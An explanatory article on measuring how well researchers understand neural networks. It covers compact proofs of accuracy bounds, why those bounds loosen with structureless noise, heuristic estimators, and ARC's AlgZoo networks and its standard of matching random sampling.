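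They tested separately whether a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. One measure of how completely the main pattern accounts for A is the ratio of the largest singular value to the next, which averages about 620 across the networks, with a standard deviation of 130. Among proofs that use only the main pattern, networks with a higher ratio tend to get tighter bounds from the same program. For the strategy with the clearest trend, an increase of 100 in the ratio goes with a bound about 2 percentage points higher, relative to the true accuracy, and the ratio accounts for 41% of the variation (R² = 0.41). In the experiments with other lists and vocabularies, R² is between 0.22 and 0.42. Faithfulness seems to matter, but most of the variation between networks comes from something else.

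If we pool all the strategies, the trend reverses, and proofs that use more understanding have looser bounds. This is Simpson's paradox. Researchers use what they understand to shorten the proof, and a shorter proof leaves out more detail. A loose bound on its own therefore doesn't show that an explanation is poor, and we can only compare bounds fairly between proofs of similar length.

### Compressing the computation

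Proof length and description length can rank the same explanations differently. Gross told Filan that a proof compresses the record of running the network on every input, while a short description compresses the network itself. "It returns the largest number" is a good short description of what the network does, but it doesn't shorten the proof, because someone still has to show that these particular weights do it. Conversely, an explanation can have more parts than the network and still shorten the proof if each input involves only a few of them.

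Proof length therefore depends partly on the architecture. DeepSeek-V3 has over 600 billion weights but uses only about 40 billion of them on each token. Gross would expect even its brute-force proof to be about as long as one for a model with 40 billion weights. Getting this shorter proof requires no understanding of DeepSeek-V3, so proof lengths are hard to compare between different kinds of network.

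### Where a threshold could lie

The results form a curve of length against tightness, and no point on it stands out as sufficient. Surprise accounting measures length and tightness in the same unit, but here length is in operations and tightness is in percentage points, with no rule for converting between them. The cubic proof is 25 percentage points tighter than the sub-cubic proof but takes about 16 times as many operations, and the scheme provides no way to decide whether the added tightness justifies the added length.

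A proof based on understanding the network should at least do better than one that requires no understanding. Someone with no understanding can run the network on half of the lists, count the rest as wrong, and prove an accuracy of about 50% with half the computation of brute force. All such proofs lie on a straight line from 0% to the true accuracy. The cubic proof is far above this line, since its 2²⁵ operations would be enough to run the network on only about 700 lists, even using the lower estimate of operations per run. But the line is a very low standard, since the variant that guarantees 57 lists is also above it, with enough operations for only about 40 runs.

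We could also require the bound to be non-vacuous. Gross and colleagues call bounds near 0% "vacuous" but leave the exact cut-off open. One natural choice is the best accuracy a network could get while ignoring its input. The best constant answer is 63, which is right for 6.1% of lists, so a higher bound proves that the network makes some use of the list. Every proof in the first table passes this test. But the cubic proof passes easily, at 95.3%, without using the fact that larger numbers get more attention, which most people would consider the main part of the explanation. A non-vacuous bound from a proof that takes less computation than brute force is therefore good evidence that someone understands something about the network, but it is too weak to establish that they understand enough.

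Gross suggested a more demanding target to Filan. Brute force takes roughly as many steps as the number of weights times the number of inputs. A good explanation should reduce this to roughly the number of weights plus the number of inputs, which is about what it takes to look at each weight and each input once.

The reason for this cut-off is that a proof that doesn't use some weight has to hold for every value of that weight, and a bad enough value could spoil at least some of the answers. It would therefore be hard to make a proof much shorter than one that reads every weight once. When a proof is close to that length, most of it confirms that the explanation matches this particular network, and a deeper explanation couldn't shorten it much. Gross added that there might still be more to understand about how the task is possible at all, which proof length would no longer measure.

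For the largest-number network, the inputs have to be left out of the sum. There are 16.8 million lists, so the sub-cubic proofs already take less computation than reading each list once, and if each list had 20 numbers the target would be astronomically high. The useful target is computation that grows linearly with the number of weights alone. None of the proofs achieves this for the whole network. The proofs that use the least computation achieve it for A and D, with an average bound of 28.3%, but the computation for V still grows with the square of the vocabulary. These proofs use about 250 operations per weight.

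"Linear" also describes how the number of operations grows across a family of networks. A single network has only one operation count, so applying the cut-off to it would require choosing an acceptable number of operations per weight, and that choice would again be arbitrary.

With a language model the inputs are usually a fixed dataset, so the sum makes more sense as a target. For a model with 1 billion weights and a dataset of 20 billion tokens, brute force would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations (weights times tokens), and the target would be about 2 × 10¹⁰ (weights plus tokens). Gross thought that, among current methods, crosscoders (sparse autoencoders that read all of a network's layers together) came closest to this target. A proof based on one would have to check how each pair of features interacts, which takes roughly as much computation as one run of the model per pair. That is less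 computation than running the model on every token only if the square of the number of features is smaller than the number of tokens, which here means fewer than about 140,000 features. Gross and Filan tried to work out during the interview whether the method would save any computation on a real language model, but they left the question open.

Another standard would be the best proof that exists. Gross favoured this for judging how well researchers have done, because no proof could reach some of the area above their curve. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest proof of a given bound is computable in principle. The brute-force proof sets an upper limit on the length, so a search through every shorter proof would eventually end, but it would take far too long to be useful, even for a network with 8,320 weights.

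Each of these cut-offs either limits only the proof's length or sets only a low minimum for the bound b. The one-line proof that accuracy is at least 0% satisfies any limit on length, so a threshold would also have to specify how close b must be to the true accuracy. A length limit linear in the number of weights is the best justified of these cut-offs, but no comparable argument supports requiring b to reach 90% of the true accuracy instead of 99%.

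## Why do the proved bounds loosen as networks grow?

A proved bound has to hold in the worst case for everything the proof leaves unexplained. In a trained network, much of the unexplained part consists of many small effects that mostly cancel out, but the bound can't account for the cancellation unless the proof shows why it happens. As a network gains parts and layers, the gap between the worst case and the network's actual behavior grows.

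### Structureless noise

Gross and colleagues call these leftovers structureless noise. They are small interactions between parts of a network that follow no pattern anyone can find.

Suppose 10,000 such effects each push a score up or down by 0.01. If they all push the same way, the total is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. If each is equally likely to push up or down, independently of the others, their variances add up to 10,000 × 0.01² = 1, so the typical total is √1 = 1. In general, n effects of size ε add up to nε in the worst case, but only to about √n × ε if they are random. The worst-case total is therefore about √n times the typical random total, or 10 times for 100 effects and 1,000 times for a million.

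Layers make this worse, because each one passes on the errors of the layer before. Suppose a network carries 1,000 numbers from layer to layer, and each weight is +1/√1,000 or −1/√1,000, chosen at random. An error of 0.01 in every number typically causes an error of about 0.01 in every number of the next layer. In the worst case, each layer multiplies the error by √1,000, or about 32. After four layers, the typical error is still about 0.01, but the worst-case error is 10,000.

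A more careful proof can use the largest singular value of each layer's weights, which limits how much the layer can increase the length of any error vector. For random weights like these it is about 2, so four layers multiply the error by at most about 16. Fifty layers would still allow a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Checking a singular value also takes more computation than reading each weight once.

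The network that returns the largest number has only one layer, but its attention table is the product of four matrices, and errors compound across these in the same way. After Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from the matrices, the product of what was left changed the attention scores within a row by at most 1.85. Increasing a number by one raises its score by about 7, so this remainder is too small to give a smaller number the higher score. Bounding the change by the largest singular value of the product gives 10.7. Bounding each matrix separately, which avoids multiplying them, gives about 43. Adding up worst cases entry by entry takes even less computation and, according to the Topos Institute slides, gives about 97.

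An error of 97 could reverse the order of two numbers up to 13 apart, and about 60% of lists contain another number within 13 of the largest. This helps explain why the average bound fell from 67.5% to 31.6% when the proof stopped multiplying out the remainder.

The bounds also loosened for the networks trained on longer lists, but those networks had one layer too, so this is evidence about longer inputs and only weak evidence about depth. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why errors don't build up across layers. If so, a proof about a deep network would have to be long or give a loose bound.

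### Testing rival explanations of one network

Apparent noise can also be structure that an explanation has missed. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to compare explanations of networks that combine rearrangements. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways. The network receives two of these rearrangements, x and y, and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as both together, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

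Each network has one layer of neurons. A neuron adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y, and replaces the sum with 0 if it is negative (a function called ReLU). It then multiplies the result by a separate weight for each possible answer.

Researchers had already explained such networks in two ways. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks turn each rearrangement into a matrix and multiply the matrices, but they did not explain how the ReLU step works. In 2024 Stander and colleagues argued that the neurons respond to cosets, which are blocks of related rearrangements, such as all those that send the first object to third place.

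Wu and colleagues found a structure that explains both sets of observations. In the main case, it is a set of five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, which trade places when the objects do. Each neuron belongs to an ordered pair of these points, and the 25 pairs together form a circuit. The circuit adds up the outputs of all 25 pairs, and the resulting score for an answer z depends only on the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹. This combination leaves every object in place exactly when z is correct, so all 14,400 inputs are the same problem with different labels.

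The proof uses this symmetry. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and a single run of that network gives the margin by which the right answer beats the best wrong one on every input. The proof then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. It counts an input as correct if the margin is larger than that bound.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and got these results:

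| Method | Mean accuracy bound | Mean time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 s |
| New explanation, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| New explanation, the 55 networks without known deviations from it | 91.7% | – |
| Coset explanation | 0% | – |

In theory, the new proof needs about 120 times less computation than brute force, because its computation grows with the square of the number of rearrangements rather than the cube. In practice, it was only three times faster at this size.

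The mean bound was 50.4% because about half of the networks got a bound near 100% and the rest got 0%. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks differed from the explanation, so the failed proofs pointed to gaps in the researchers' understanding. Some networks had no neurons for certain pairs of points. In others, a direction that should have been the same for all pairs varied.

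The zero for cosets is harder to interpret. The neurons respond to cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed, but this doesn't explain how the neurons work together, so the proof has to allow for the worst case. The idealised network still gets answers right by some margin, but the allowance for everything unexplained is much larger than that margin.

Wu and colleagues warn against treating such a result as a refutation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof takes judgement and someone else might find a less wasteful way to do it. They consider a tight bound strong evidence for an explanation, but a loose one only weak evidence against it. Experiments that intervene inside the network, by contrast, seem able to support a false explanation. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true, the results still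 supported it.

### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that add two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Each network has 512 neurons and gets all 3,481 possible sums right. Earlier researchers had found that such networks place each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and use several circles with different spacings. For each circle, the network averages the positions of the two inputs, which gives a point at half the angle of their sum. The MLP layer then has to double the angle. The earlier researchers had confirmed that it does by running the layer on every input, but this doesn't explain how the layer doubles the angle.

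Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral. If k is the angle between consecutive numbers on a circle and c is a possible answer, then

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. A network can't compute the integral exactly, but it can add up the areas of thin rectangles under the curve, and each neuron supplies one rectangle. The main evidence is that a neuron has one angle for its input and another for its output, and the second is almost exactly twice the first, as the formula requires.

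This explanation gives a proof that takes little computation. After the proof separates out a simpler linear part, the slope of the curve is never more than 2, so the curve stays close to the top of a narrow rectangle. Adding up the largest possible gaps takes a fixed amount of work per neuron. The result doesn't depend on a, b or c, so it covers every input. The proof also adds an allowance for neurons whose output angle isn't exactly double their input angle.

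The table gives the error as a share of the integral's average size, for the four circles in the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely.

| Frequency of the circle | Actual error | Proved bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

These bounds are informative, since they are below the vacuous bound of 1, but they are 11 to 16 times larger than the actual errors. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and the excess in one place partly cancels the shortage next to it. Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently, so they leave it out of the proof.

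In 100 of the 151 trained networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output. These networks had 358 circles in total. On 82% of the circles, the actual errors were all below 0.1, and the median bound for those circles was 47% of a naive bound.

The proof bounds the error of one part of the network, so it does not guarantee any particular accuracy. It also leaves out a smaller mechanism that Yip and colleagues found, in which neurons use a second frequency, twice the first, to help with sums where the main signal is weak.

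The proof suggests that a bound need not loosen just because the network is larger. If the neurons are evenly spaced, doubling their number halves both the width of each rectangle and the worst-case error from the rectangles. Adding neurons tightens this bound because the explanation covers how they fit together.

### Proofs built from crosscoders

Researchers had to work out a new proof by hand in each of these cases. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a general recipe that could in principle turn any crosscoder into a proof about the network it was trained on. The recipe bounds the error one layer at a time, in order. Each layer's error is at most the previous layer's error multiplied by the largest factor by which the current layer can magnify a difference, plus any new error the current layer introduces. The errors therefore compound as in the calculation above.

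The researchers tried parts of the recipe on a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories. To keep the calculation short, the recipe treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered and counts the other features as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplies on average only 30% of a neuron's total input from features, so most of that input counts as error.

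They then trained crosscoders with a penalty on the weaker features. This raised the share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% with about 20% more error. In one layer, a crosscoder with a moderate penalty kept 63% of its recovered loss when only the strongest feature at each neuron was kept, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. A stronger penalty reduced that layer's recovered loss by about half.

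Even so, the bound for the whole model is vacuous. The bounds are informative only within a single MLP layer, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* does not yet fully treat attention. The penalty also changes only the crosscoder, so it can't remove noise from the network itself. Another attempt at automation, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), combines automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

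### Estimating the errors instead

ARC concluded from the first of these proofs that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. A proof has to cover every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the behaviour in question. In an image model, for example, one neuron may detect curves by reading from an earlier curve detector. Proving this would require showing that no other neuron cancels the earlier detector's signal. Researchers normally assume no such neuron exists unless they find one.

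ARC argues more generally that a lack of structure is very hard to prove. For example, nobody has proved that the digits of π are evenly distributed. ARC would therefore apply the presumption of independence to a network's noise, estimating the error terms as if they were unrelated.

Gabriel Wu (not the Wu who led the work on rearrangements) tried this in *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) on a network that returns the largest of ten numbers. For each possible largest number, the estimator calculates how the attention on that number and on the others varies across random lists, and summarises each distribution by ten averages. It combines these distributions as if they were independent to get the scores, and then the average probability that the network gives to the right answer.

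The estimate took about three seconds to calculate and was 99.992%, compared with a true figure of 99.990%. The closest proved result is the cubic proof for lists of ten numbers, which guarantees an average of 91.4% for networks whose actual accuracy is 99.88%. The comparison is not exact, because Gabriel Wu measured the probability assigned to the right answer instead of the share of right answers, and used only lists without repeats.

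A figure near 100% is also easy to match, since any estimator that tends to overestimate would come close. A better test used 100 copies of the network with random noise added to every weight, and the estimates for these were on average about 2.5 percentage points too high. Using more than ten averages per distribution lowered the estimates, so summarising each distribution with only ten probably causes some of the excess.

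An accurate estimate may still fall short of full understanding as surprise accounting defines it. Gabriel Wu had not done the accounting but strongly suspected that the argument's total surprise was over the limit.

### What an estimate gives up

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes such estimates as open to revision. Even a very weak connection that the estimate left out can change the answer. If each pair of the 10,000 effects of size 0.01 in the earlier example had a correlation of just 0.01, the variance of the total would be 10,000 × 0.01² × (1 + 9,999 × 0.01), or about 101, so the typical total would be about 10 instead of 1. An estimator that treated the effects as independent would be wrong by a factor of ten, and its output would not show the error.

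Unlike a proved lower bound, an estimate can be too high, and the estimates for the noisy copies were too high on average. For anyone who wants to rely on the network, an overestimate is more dangerous than an underestimate.

Proofs can also use some probability. A theorem about random inputs specifies how likely each input is, so a proof can assume the worst about the unusual ones. In 100 fair coin tosses, for example, the chance of fewer than 35 or more than 65 heads is about 0.2%, so a proof could assume the worst about those cases and lower the accuracy it proves by only about 0.2 percentage points. This doesn't work for noise in the weights, because the weights are fixed numbers and the theorem gives no distribution for them.

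Another option is to change the network. The paper that gave the first proofs lists fine-tuning (further training) as one way to deal with noise, alongside estimates and sampling. Among the networks trained to find the largest number, those with less noise in their attention tables tended to get tighter bounds, so reducing noise should help. But it may take a lot of compute, as training OpenAI's weight-sparse networks did.

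The two sides agree more than this dispute suggests, since Gross and colleagues also propose replacing worst-case bounds with typical-case estimates. Estimates seem better for measuring understanding, though a guarantee still requires a proof. A bound may be loose because the explanation is poor or because of noise that has no explanation, and the bound alone doesn't show which.

### Can AI systems find better proofs?

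Part of the difficulty with proofs about networks is the labour involved. *Interactions between crosscoder features* identifies the key bottleneck as the need to write a proof by hand for each model and task. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and in 2024 the team behind the first proofs about networks had already listed automatic formalisation among its open problems, citing Google DeepMind's AlphaProof as an example.

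Handling rounding is also laborious. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argued that a model with even a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools, and that conclusions that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact are irrelevant. Gross and colleagues left a gap between rounded and exact arithmetic. Closing it would be long but fairly routine work, which AI provers should be able to do.

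In most of mathematics, any correct proof settles the question. Brute force already provides one for a network with finitely many inputs, so the aim here is a much shorter proof. The network limits how short that proof can be, however capable the AI system searching for it.

Nobody knows how far the published proofs are from that limit. An AI system might find a pattern in what people have taken for noise, such as a reason why the rectangles' errors cancel in the addition network. That would tighten the bound while adding little to the proof's length. Proof length doesn't include the computation used to find the proof, so the system could search for as long as anyone was willing to run it. If a strong prover searched hard and found nothing, that would be some evidence that the noise has no short explanation. The prover could then try retraining the network until a short proof exists.

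## How large a network has been fully understood by this standard?

The largest trained network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. It belongs to AlgZoo, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers trained on simple algorithmic tasks, which ARC released in January 2026. The networks in the collection have between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC has also put substantial effort into a network with 432 weights but has not fully explained it. The standard comes from surprise accounting and requires that the total surprise of an explanation not exceed the bits of optimization that selected the network.

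ARC released the collection partly to redirect effort. It thinks that researchers who want complete explanations have worked too much on partly understanding enormous networks and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. It studied three of the networks closely:

| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's handmade version | Does ARC claim full understanding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
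| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Yes, fairly confidently |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | No |

### Finding the second-largest number

The task for all three networks is to give the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 0.5, 1.2, 0.8, the answer is the third position. The numbers come from a standard normal distribution, so they can be negative and almost never tie.

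The networks are recurrent, which means that they take in the list one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. Between steps, a network keeps d hidden numbers, one for each of its neurons. They start at 0, and each new number x changes them by the rule

h_new = ReLU(W·h + u·x)

Here h is the list of hidden numbers, W is a d × d table of weights, u contains one weight per neuron, and ReLU replaces negative values with 0. After the last step, another table of weights turns the hidden numbers into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. A network with d neurons that reads lists of length n has d + d² + nd weights. That is 10 weights for two neurons and lists of two, and 432 for 16 neurons and lists of ten.

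### The network with ten weights

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC's handmade version finds it with two neurons. If the first number is x and the second is y, the neurons hold ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) after the first step, and their difference is x. After the second step, they hold ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x − y). The score for the first position is neuron 1 minus neuron 2, which equals y − x, and the score for the second position is x − y. The first position therefore wins exactly when x is smaller.

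The trained network does nearly the same thing. To show this, ARC first rescales the neurons so that the two input weights become +1 and −1. This leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, because the weights out of each neuron are divided by the same positive number that multiplies the weights into it. The four weights in W then have the same signs as in the handmade version, but their sizes differ from 1. The sizes are a and b for neuron 1, and c and d for neuron 2, where a and d are at most 1 and b and c are at least 1.

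Let Δ be the score for the second position minus the score for the first. Δ equals q times neuron 2 minus p times neuron 1, where p and q are positive numbers from the output weights. Each list is a point (x, y) on a plane, and the plane divides into six wedges according to the sign of x and which neurons are above 0.

| Sign of x | Range of y | Neurons above 0 | Δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | Above cx | 1 | p(ax − y) |
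| Positive | Between ax and cx | Both | (pa + qc)x − (p + q)y |
| Positive | Below ax | 2 | q(cx − y) |
| Negative | Above dx | 1 | p(bx − y) |
| Negative | Between bx and dx | Both | (pb + qd)x − (p + q)y |
| Negative | Below bx | 2 | q(dx − y) |

The network is right if Δ is negative when y is larger than x and positive when y is smaller. This always holds in the four wedges where only one neuron is above 0. In the top row, for example, y is larger than cx and therefore larger than x. Since ax is no larger than x, Δ is negative.

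All the mistakes happen in the two wedges where both neurons are above 0. The line y = x runs through these wedges, and the network switches its answer on the line where Δ is 0. The two lines would coincide if the coefficients of x and y were equal, but in the trained network the coefficients differ by about 1 part in 2,048, which tilts the switching line away from y = x by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each wedge. A pair of independent normal numbers is equally likely to point in any direction on the plane, so the share of lists that fall between the lines is 2 × (1/4,096) divided by 2π, or about 1 in 13,000.

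This is very close to the error rate that ARC measured by running the network. The calculation takes a few operations, but finding such a small error rate by sampling takes tens of thousands of random lists.

### Forty bits

ARC then counts the coincidences the explanation relies on. Rescaling the neurons adds no surprise. Checking the signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights in W is larger or smaller than 1, adds 14 bits. Checking which coefficient is larger in each of the four wedges with one neuron above 0 adds 4 bits. The near-equalities in the other two wedges add 22 bits, 11 for each wedge. The total is about 40 bits. The estimate is almost exact, so no surprise remains about the accuracy.

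The count is a little too high. In the four wedges with one neuron above 0, the ratio of the coefficients is a, b, c or d to 1, so the 4 bits for comparing them repeat information already given by the sizes of the weights in W. Only p and q matter among the output weights, so two signs are enough instead of four. The same explanation therefore takes about 34 bits.

Whether 40 or 34 bits is low enough depends on how much optimization selected the network, which ARC doesn't measure. ARC says its total "plausibly matches" the optimization, since training probably had to make the coefficients in the last two wedges nearly equal. This is a reasonable argument for the 22 bits, but it gives less support for the rest. For instance, swapping the two neurons changes the weights but not the behaviour, so networks this accurate are at least twice as common as 34 bits would imply. They are more common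 still if networks with other patterns of signs also do the task well.

The figures also depend on which random networks are used for comparison. A match to 1 part in 2,048 counts as 11 bits only if that ratio varies fairly evenly across those networks, over a range about as wide as its typical size.

The network is small enough that someone could test the claim directly. A behaviour with a rarity of 33 bits appears in about one in 9 billion random networks, and checking a network with ten weights takes perhaps a few dozen operations. Once someone had decided how to draw the random weights, an ordinary computer could check enough networks to estimate the rarity. Until someone runs that test, ARC's description of itself as "relatively comfortable" with the claim seems about right. The explanation itself is hard to fault, since it gives the error rate from the weights and shows how to build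 a perfect version.

### Why checking every wedge stops working

The explanation of the ten-weight network covers its wedges one by one, an approach ARC itself calls "pretty brute force". Deeper networks can have far too many regions for this approach.

The network with 432 weights has 16 neurons that run for ten steps, and at each step each neuron is either above 0 or not. This allows at most 2¹⁶⁰ patterns, or about 10⁴⁸, but many of them can't occur. After the first step, for example, the pattern depends only on whether the first input number is positive. Counting how many regions 16 boundaries can divide the inputs into at each step, given how few numbers the network has received by then, lowers the limit only to about 2¹¹⁰.

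The actual number of regions may be far below these limits, but the method would fail even with far fewer regions than they allow. At 32 bits each, 432 weights allow at most 13,824 bits of optimization, so an explanation that needed even 1 bit per region would exceed that total after about 14,000 regions.

The method would also take far too much computation. By comparison, testing the network on ten thousand random lists would take about 29 million multiplications, or about 2,900 per list, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. This would usually give the accuracy to within a few tenths of a percentage point.

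### Thirty-two weights

The network with four neurons and lists of three is already deep enough that ARC wouldn't accept an explanation that only checks every region. ARC shortened the work by using approximate symmetries, which let one calculation replace several.

The ten-weight network shows how a symmetry can help. If a equalled d, b equalled c and p equalled q, changing the signs of both x and y would change only the sign of Δ. Checking the three wedges with positive x would then cover the other three. Establishing the symmetry adds some surprise, since those weights might not have matched, but in a larger network one symmetry can replace many checks. A trained network's symmetries are only approximate, so using them introduces some error.

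ARC made two estimates of the 32-weight network's accuracy, using different symmetries and different amounts of computation. It tested them by adding random noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies, because an estimate for a single network can be close by luck. The method was about as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation.

ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network, which gets 1.5% of lists wrong. A full explanation has to predict those failures as well as the successes. The analysis led to a handmade network that is right on 99.99% of lists, which is evidence that ARC understands the task and a good way to do it. But the handmade network makes far fewer errors than the trained one, so it can't by itself account for the trained network's mistakes.

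### What ARC found in the 432-weight network

In the largest of the three networks, ARC looked for neurons that compute something recognisable and, after rescaling, found five. The table, which uses ARC's numbering, shows an idealised version of these neurons processing a list that begins 0.5, 1.2, 0.8, 0.3.

| New number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
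| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Neurons 2 and 4 keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 becomes the sum of the old values of neurons 2 and 4, which is the largest number before the new one (or 0 if all were negative). Neuron 4 becomes the amount by which the new number exceeds this maximum. When 1.2 arrives, the maximum so far is 0.5, so neuron 4 becomes 0.7. At the next step, neuron 2 becomes 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2.

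Neuron 7 gives the current maximum minus the newest number. Neurons 6 and 1 do the same, except that neuron 6 omits the number just before the newest from the maximum, and neuron 1 omits the one before that. In the last row, neuron 1 omits 1.2, so it gives 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, while neuron 7 gives 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9.

ARC calls these leave-one-out maximums, and they provide much of the information the task requires. Omitting a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is the second-largest number. In the example, the gap between neurons 1 and 7 shows that 1.2 was the largest number so far and 0.8 the next largest.

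ARC extended the idea into a handmade network that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and is right on 99% of lists. Part of the remaining error may come from the zeros in these formulas, because the maximums don't determine the second-largest number when at most one number on the list is positive. This happens for about 1.1% of lists (11 in 1,024).

The handmade network can't be a copy of the trained network's method, though, because it needs 22 neurons and the trained one has only 16. ARC matched only a few neurons between the two. The five neurons above were relatively easy because each has strong connections to only a few others, while most of the remaining 11 have many. Even the five match their formulas only approximately, and ARC hasn't worked out the effect of the small discrepancies, which matter more in neurons that build on several others.

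So ARC has part of a mechanism but cannot derive the 95.3% figure from it. It expects that a successful estimate would have to combine, mostly automatically, features like these with the symmetry-based checking that worked on the smaller networks. ARC has posed this as an open challenge, with the accuracy of random sampling as the target, and would consider success a major breakthrough.

### Readers' attempts

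Two readers of ARC's post discussed the 432-weight network in the comments. One fitted a formula to the input that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 each receive from the network's previous state. The formula adds a multiple of the largest number so far to a multiple of the second-largest, and the multiples depend on how many steps ago the largest number arrived. It fits very well, with an R² of 0.992, though closer to 0.95 on some subsets.

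The reader rightly called this "far from a complete explanation" by ARC's standards. The explanation covers four neurons, doesn't show how the network tracks the second-largest number's position, and only partly explains how the weights produce the pattern.

A good fit to observed values also falls short of a mechanistic estimate. ARC's overview of its research gives nearly the same case as an example of what to avoid, concluding that two neurons are correlated because they were correlated on 100 samples. The fitted formula might fail on untested lists, and only a derivation from the weights would rule that out. An R² of 0.992 also leaves a typical error of about 9% of the standard deviation. An error that small can change the answer, because the second- and third-largest of ten normal numbers are only about 0.35 apart on average, and often much closer.

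The other reader, Martin Keane, looked at the network as a whole. Switching off almost any neuron lowered the accuracy sharply, so the 11 that ARC hadn't explained can't be ignored. Keane found that the hidden numbers follow a spiral over the steps, so that the final angle encodes a position on the list. A correction about a quarter of the size separates the position of the second-largest number from that of the largest, and its sign depends on which of the two came first.

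A respondent asked whether Keane could turn this into an estimate of accuracy, and pointed out that this would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane's next attempt partly did this. After a large number arrives, the pattern of which neurons are above 0 is quite stable. If the pattern is known at every step, ReLU becomes linear, and all the later steps multiply together into a single matrix. There is one such matrix for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy. That makes 90 matrices, far fewer than the number of regions, which could be as high as 2¹¹⁰.

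These matrices describe lists in which only the two largest numbers count. Keane also found that the network is right 100% of the time when the other eight numbers are set to zero, so its mistakes on ordinary lists must come from those eight. An accuracy estimate that ignored them would be near 100%, about 5 percentage points too high. Running the network on 20 random lists would typically give an estimate about as close. None of the features found so far explains how the eight smaller numbers cause mistakes on about one list in 20.

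### Since January 2026

Nobody appears to have solved the challenge. In mid-November 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) listed no posts announcing a solution. Most of its later technical work concerns random networks and other random structures, for which it has found good estimators. ARC regards its analysis of the three AlgZoo networks as a warm-up for automatic methods. In its June overview, it says that continued failure to understand simple examples of learned structure would be "a huge red flag". In *returning to arc*, Christiano writes that if the whole approach fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

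AI systems already contribute to the theory. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved a stronger version of ARC's conjecture about matching random sampling. But that conjecture is a precise mathematical statement about computations in general, and one counterexample was enough to disprove it. The AlgZoo challenge requires a method that works on particular trained weights, including their irregularities.

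AI systems can also build small networks that are easy to describe. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), Claude models wrote the weights of transformers without training them on data. The researchers took Claude Opus 5.5's best network for each of 13 algorithmic tasks and had it rebuilt from a description of at most 200 words. Every rebuilt network scored 100% on hidden tests, but the control networks did too, so the scores can't show how much the descriptions helped.

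Such a network starts from a design, as ARC's handmade ones do, so its explanation exists before its weights. The 432-weight network was trained, so any explanation has to be worked out afterwards. The 22-neuron design shows that knowing a good way to do the task can still leave most of a trained network unexplained.

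## Is matching random sampling a workable bar instead?

Matching random sampling is a workable test, because anyone can measure whether an estimate deduced from the weights is at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. So far, though, these estimates have passed mainly on networks with random weights.

Matching random sampling became ARC's main goal in 2025. ARC had worked on mechanistic estimates for years without a particular benchmark for deciding when one was good enough. Surprise accounting has a threshold, but nobody has a reliable way to choose a reference class for a trained network or to count its bits of optimization. Measuring squared error for a given amount of compute requires neither a reference class nor a bit count. ARC also finds it easier to work with and more relevant to uses such as estimating the probability of a rare failure.

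### How accurate sampling is

Suppose a network is right on 95.3% of lists. If each list scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the variance of the score is 0.953 × 0.047, or about 0.045. Estimating the network's accuracy from N random lists gives an expected squared error of 0.045/N. The typical error is therefore about 2.1 percentage points with 100 lists and 0.21 with 10,000, and each further decimal place of precision takes 100 times as much computation.

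ARC writes the number of samples as 1/ε², where ε is a tolerance. The expected squared error of sampling is then ε² times the variance.

### The matching sampling principle

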